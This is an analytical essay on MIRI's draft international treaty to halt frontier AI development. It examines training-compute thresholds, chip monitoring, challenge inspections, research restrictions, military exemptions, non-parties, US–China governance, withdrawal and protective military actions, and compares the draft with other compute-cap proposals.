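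The drafters' case for near-universal coverage is that a single developer, in any country, could endanger everyone. They admit that governments do not yet have the political will to sign. The draft treaty has 15 articles, with a commentary on most of them. A technical body would run the monitoring under an Executive Council, whose first two members would be the United States and China.

### Limits on training

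Article IV would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show the technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an agreed list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

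By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can download many of them, so the parties could not stop people from using them. They could still prevent large modifications, so the draft bans further training of older models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the institute chose cautious limits because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs. The institute also expects algorithms to improve before any agreement takes effect. Governments have accepted limits below existing levels in the past. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

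### Chips, factories and inspections

Article V requires every cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. Chips in separate machines count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together or have fast connections between them. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centers could stay where they are, but the owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into larger buildings and use them remotely.

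Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Under the opening section's assumptions, which use slower 16-bit arithmetic, reaching 10²⁴ would take about five years. Either way, an owner whose chips fall just below the limit could not easily train a forbidden model alone.

Each government would have to give the technical body a register of its clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and the body's approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, because otherwise an owner could report chips as scrap and repair them in secret.

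The draft is inconsistent about how fast this could happen. Article V gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster. In an appendix, governments are expected to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100, with two years allowed for the rest. The appendix's schedule is more realistic, because satellites cannot detect a site with only 20 chips. Governments would have to find such sites through compulsory reporting, sales records, rewards for owners who come forward, and sting operations against illegal dealers. Foreign inspectors could not run stings, so they would depend heavily on the host country's police.

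Article VI extends monitoring to the factories. Plants that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the Executive Council could limit total production so that no country stockpiled chips for a later race. Under Article VII, inspectors, cameras and other equipment would monitor the chips continuously, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the technical body could not verify.

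Article X allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year of undeclared sites in each country. The host would have 24 hours to grant access, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. This deadline is much shorter than the Chemical Weapons Convention's, but the Executive Council would first have to approve the inspection unanimously.

### How a lower limit multiplies the work

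Proposals for a worldwide limit on training predate MIRI's draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) presented an early version, and *Taking control* (2023) recommended a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Other proposed caps are up to a thousand times higher. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10²⁵ as a possible initial ceiling. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) sets the cap at 10²⁷. *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2023) also starts at 10²⁷, but that cap includes the computation used to run a model.

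The table combines the limits that Koopmanschap and Barten collected with the opening section's estimate of what an H100 can do in 90 days. Roughly a million chips might remain unaccounted for worldwide, and the last row shows how many clusters they could form that are large enough to break each ban.

| | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
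| Ban on training above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Monitoring, licensing or reporting above | 10²² FLOP | None given | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Cluster size or speed that triggers oversight | 16 H100s | None given | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) |
| H100s needed to break the ban in 90 days | About 320 | About 3,200 | About 320,000 | About 320,000 |
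| Clusters of that size from a million chips | About 3,100 | About 310 | 3 | 3 |

The same million chips could therefore be enough for three secret violations of the most permissive ban or about 3,100 of the strictest. The possible owners also differ, because only governments and very large companies could assemble 320,000 H100s, while a university or a small company could own 320.

Keeping one American and one Chinese inspector on duty at all times at 1,000 declared sites would also require about 8,400 inspectors, each working 40 hours a week. Cameras and other equipment could reduce that number, but only as fast as both governments learned to trust them.

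A higher limit would be much easier to enforce, but it would let developers train models with 26 times the compute of Llama 3.1-405B. That would defeat the limit's purpose if a dangerous model needed only ten times as much compute as Llama. The choice of limit depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs, which nobody can yet measure.

### Better algorithms and a falling limit

A fixed limit weakens over time because the compute needed for a given capability falls, by a factor of three each year according to the historical estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years. To keep the same models out of reach, the parties would then have to lower the ban's threshold to roughly 10²³ FLOP. If they left it at 10²⁴, developers could legally train models that would take about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today.

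The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that put the rate at roughly two- to sixfold a year, while the highest estimate in *The Closing Window* is sixtyfold. The table shows how soon each rate would undermine a limit of 10²⁴. The last column assumes a 90-day run on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Until 10²³ FLOP is enough | Until 10²² FLOP is enough | Until 16 H100s are enough |
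|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 4.3 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 2.7 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |
| Sixtyfold | 7 months | 13 months | 9 months |

These rates are hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models trained with similar amounts of compute, and its estimates of the yearly gain vary 16-fold, from 0.1 to 1.6 points on its capability scale, with a median of about 0.4.

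A single yearly rate may also be misleading. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more as training runs grow, so much of the measured progress may have come from larger runs. If so, small hidden clusters would benefit less than the average suggests, and a ban on large runs would also slow progress. However, this evidence is partly extrapolated, and one new method that worked well on a few chips could undermine a treaty that relied on this pattern.

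The parties would therefore need a quick way to change the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a panel of experts that would lower the limit whenever a model needed less compute than earlier models to reach a given score on broad tests. They also say current tests are imprecise enough to require a large safety margin. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

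Aarne and Petrie think governing the moving frontier is enough, because the large, monitored developers should stay ahead of any hidden rival. But under MIRI's halt, legal developers would have to stay at 10²⁴ FLOP and use approved techniques, so a hidden project could overtake them. A thousand secret H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. After two years of threefold annual progress, that run would be equivalent to about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, and no legal model would be nearly as capable.

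### Restricting research

To slow algorithmic progress as well, Article VIII of MIRI's proposed treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, allows training outside monitored facilities, or improves AI chips and how they are made. The technical body would decide which restricted research could proceed under its supervision and which would be prohibited. Governments could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

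*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many past innovations would have been possible under various compute caps and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the experiments used to develop new methods are requiring more compute. If the trend continues, the typical innovation that needs substantial compute will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s by 2028, and caps at that level might then slow research.

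Research is much harder to inspect than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Inspectors might find almost no trace of a small group working on a new approach with ordinary computers.

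Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea but argue that this restriction is necessary. Their best evidence is the transformer, a single advance that by one estimate reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could make many unmonitored clusters dangerous before the parties had time to lower their limits.

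### What the draft says about armed forces

The draft has no military exemption. Its training limits bind governments as well as companies, and every cluster above 16 H100s, whoever owns it, has to be in a declared facility.

Article VII's one concession is that the technical body would coordinate different kinds of monitoring for different sites, depending on how likely the owner was to use the chips for AI and how sensitive the site was for national security. Sensitive sites "might have" more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits. The commentary accepts that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring, but says someone must still verify that their data centers are not used for dangerous AI work. It also warns that other countries may consider the special treatment unfair.

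The draft leaves the rest to negotiation. It does not define a sensitive site, limit how many a country may have, or specify how much access inspectors must keep and what evidence would replace the access they lose. A neutral data center or a monitoring processor might supply some of that evidence, but neither is ready.

The concession covers only checks on how chips are used, so the rules on training would still apply. Suppose the US Army wanted to fine-tune a model with 5 × 10²² FLOP, about as much as 16 H100s can perform in 90 days. It would have to give the technical body supervised access to its code and training data, and a Chinese inspector could refuse permission. The commentary calls for safeguards on classified data, but these would not remove the Chinese veto. Both countries' armed forces seem very unlikely to accept this.

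The draft also does little about military uses of AI. For example, it would not stop an army from installing an existing model in a drone. An appendix on possible first steps suggests that the United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals.

The treaty's articles contain no military exemption, but the council's voting rules could create one. Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so if the body ordered an American military data center to switch off its chips, the United States could block the order. It could also block a challenge inspection on its own territory, and China could do the same. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection can be stopped only if three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it.

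### Countries that stay out

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The draft treaty therefore has to deal with countries that never sign.

The treaty's main tool is denying hardware to non-parties. Parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and would need the technical body's permission to sell them other chips made with 28-nanometer or newer technology, such as the processors in phones and laptops. Companies in non-parties could still rent monitored AI chips abroad unless the parties decided to stop that too.

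The incentive to join is the right to own, make and use AI chips under supervision. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offered access to peaceful nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues also mention security benefits, access to shared AI infrastructure and, if these fail, sanctions. A country that wants data centers but cannot make its own chips would have a strong reason to join. The offer would matter less to a country with its own chip factories or a large stock of chips.

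Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but may be unable to sign the treaty as a state. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it accepts nuclear inspections under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues suggest copying this arrangement. China would have to accept it, since tracking new chips would require inspectors in Taiwan's factories.

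### Who pays and who decides

The members of the Executive Council would pay the treaty's regular budget and decide how to share it, so at first the United States and China would pay all of it. The draft gives no estimate of the cost. Each government would also have expenses at home, which might include buying chips from small owners, subsidizing their electricity or compensating companies for lost property. At MIRI's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, buying 100,000 chips would cost about $3.1 billion.

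The United States and China would control nearly all decisions. They would appoint the head of the technical body and could agree on amendments that bound every other party. Other countries could propose changes and attend a review conference every three years, but would have no vote unless the council admitted them. The technical body would also have to give both countries everything it learned, including inspection results from other countries. The draft gives no other party the same right.

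Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that it reflects who has power over AI and keeps decisions fast. Both points are reasonable, but a country such as India or France would have to let American and Chinese officials inspect its data centers and approve its medium-sized training runs, without a vote on the rules. The commentary acknowledges that major powers will join only if the agreement serves their interests, and leaves open who else might get a seat.

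Two members with vetoes could also deadlock. If the United States accused China of cheating, China could block the council from declaring a violation. Each country would then have to rely on its own intelligence and its ability to respond, much as it would without a treaty.

### Withdrawal and the use of force

A country could leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. This requirement is meant to prevent a country from building up computing power inside the treaty and then racing ahead outside it.

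The clause requires the most cooperation from a government that has just decided to leave the treaty. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that followed. Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers, such as switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's chips, or licenses that chips would need to keep working. These would make withdrawal harmful to the country that leaves, but would also give each country a way to attack the other's economy.

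Article XII backs up these rules by authorizing "Protective Actions". A party with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or destroy them in a military strike. It should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, and it would have to stop once the danger was over. Other parties would promise not to retaliate.

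These actions could also target countries that had never signed. Scher and colleagues base them on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, but those countries would not have agreed that this right covers a strike on a data center. The attacker would judge the evidence itself, and the Executive Council would review the action afterward. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could veto any criticism. Scher and colleagues think clear threats will make attacks less likely, but a mistaken attack could start a war.

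### Surveillance and concentrated power

The draft would also give governments new powers over their own citizens. They would track researchers' jobs, question them about their work and decide what they could publish. An authoritarian government could use the same powers against critics. Its officials could also attend interviews between its scientists and foreign inspectors, which would discourage the scientists from speaking freely.

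Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk but consider the alternative worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might hold unprecedented power. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and keep some nuclear research secret. They suggest limiting the powers the treaty would create through narrow rules, transparency and international control. Article X would void contracts that silence whistleblowers and would require the treaty's parties to offer whistleblowers asylum.

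This reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close and the treaty would prevent it. It is weaker as a defense of the specific powers in the draft, because it compares them with an uncontrolled race instead of a lighter agreement. An agreement that only counted chips and limited large training runs would need much less information about individuals. It would also allow algorithms to keep improving, so the case for watching researchers depends heavily on how fast better algorithms would undermine the limits.

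### Starting with two countries or with many

Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to take part eventually, but an appendix describes a possible path that begins with the United States and China:

1. The two countries make joint promises on AI, begin to track chips and start research on verification.
2. They exchange confidential reports each year on their most important AI systems and data centers, and announce large training runs in advance.
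3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used, while other countries begin to make commitments.
4. The group adopts the full treaty.

The argument for starting with the two countries is that they have most of the leading developers and enough influence to bring in many others. They could also reach an agreement faster, since fewer governments could block it, and they could test inspections on each other before asking other countries to accept them. Their current talks on AI incidents would be a modest start.

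Tracking new chips requires the cooperation of governments besides the United States and China from the start, because chipmaking depends on factories in Taiwan and South Korea and on Dutch machines. A two-country agreement would also give developers a reason to move to Southeast Asia or the Gulf before countries there joined. Governments that helped write the rules would probably be more willing to enforce them, and a wider council could make it harder for the United States and China to excuse each other's violations. But a wider council would also be slower, and if every member kept a veto, more governments could block an inspection.

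The two tasks can start with different members. The United States and China could negotiate training limits and access to their military sites between themselves, because each is mainly worried about the other. Chip tracking could begin at the same time with the few governments that host the essential factories, then expand to those with large data centers. This would leave most countries out of the first negotiations but include those whose absence would do the most damage. The United States and China would then have to share decisions on chip production with their suppliers, which MIRI's two-member council does not require.
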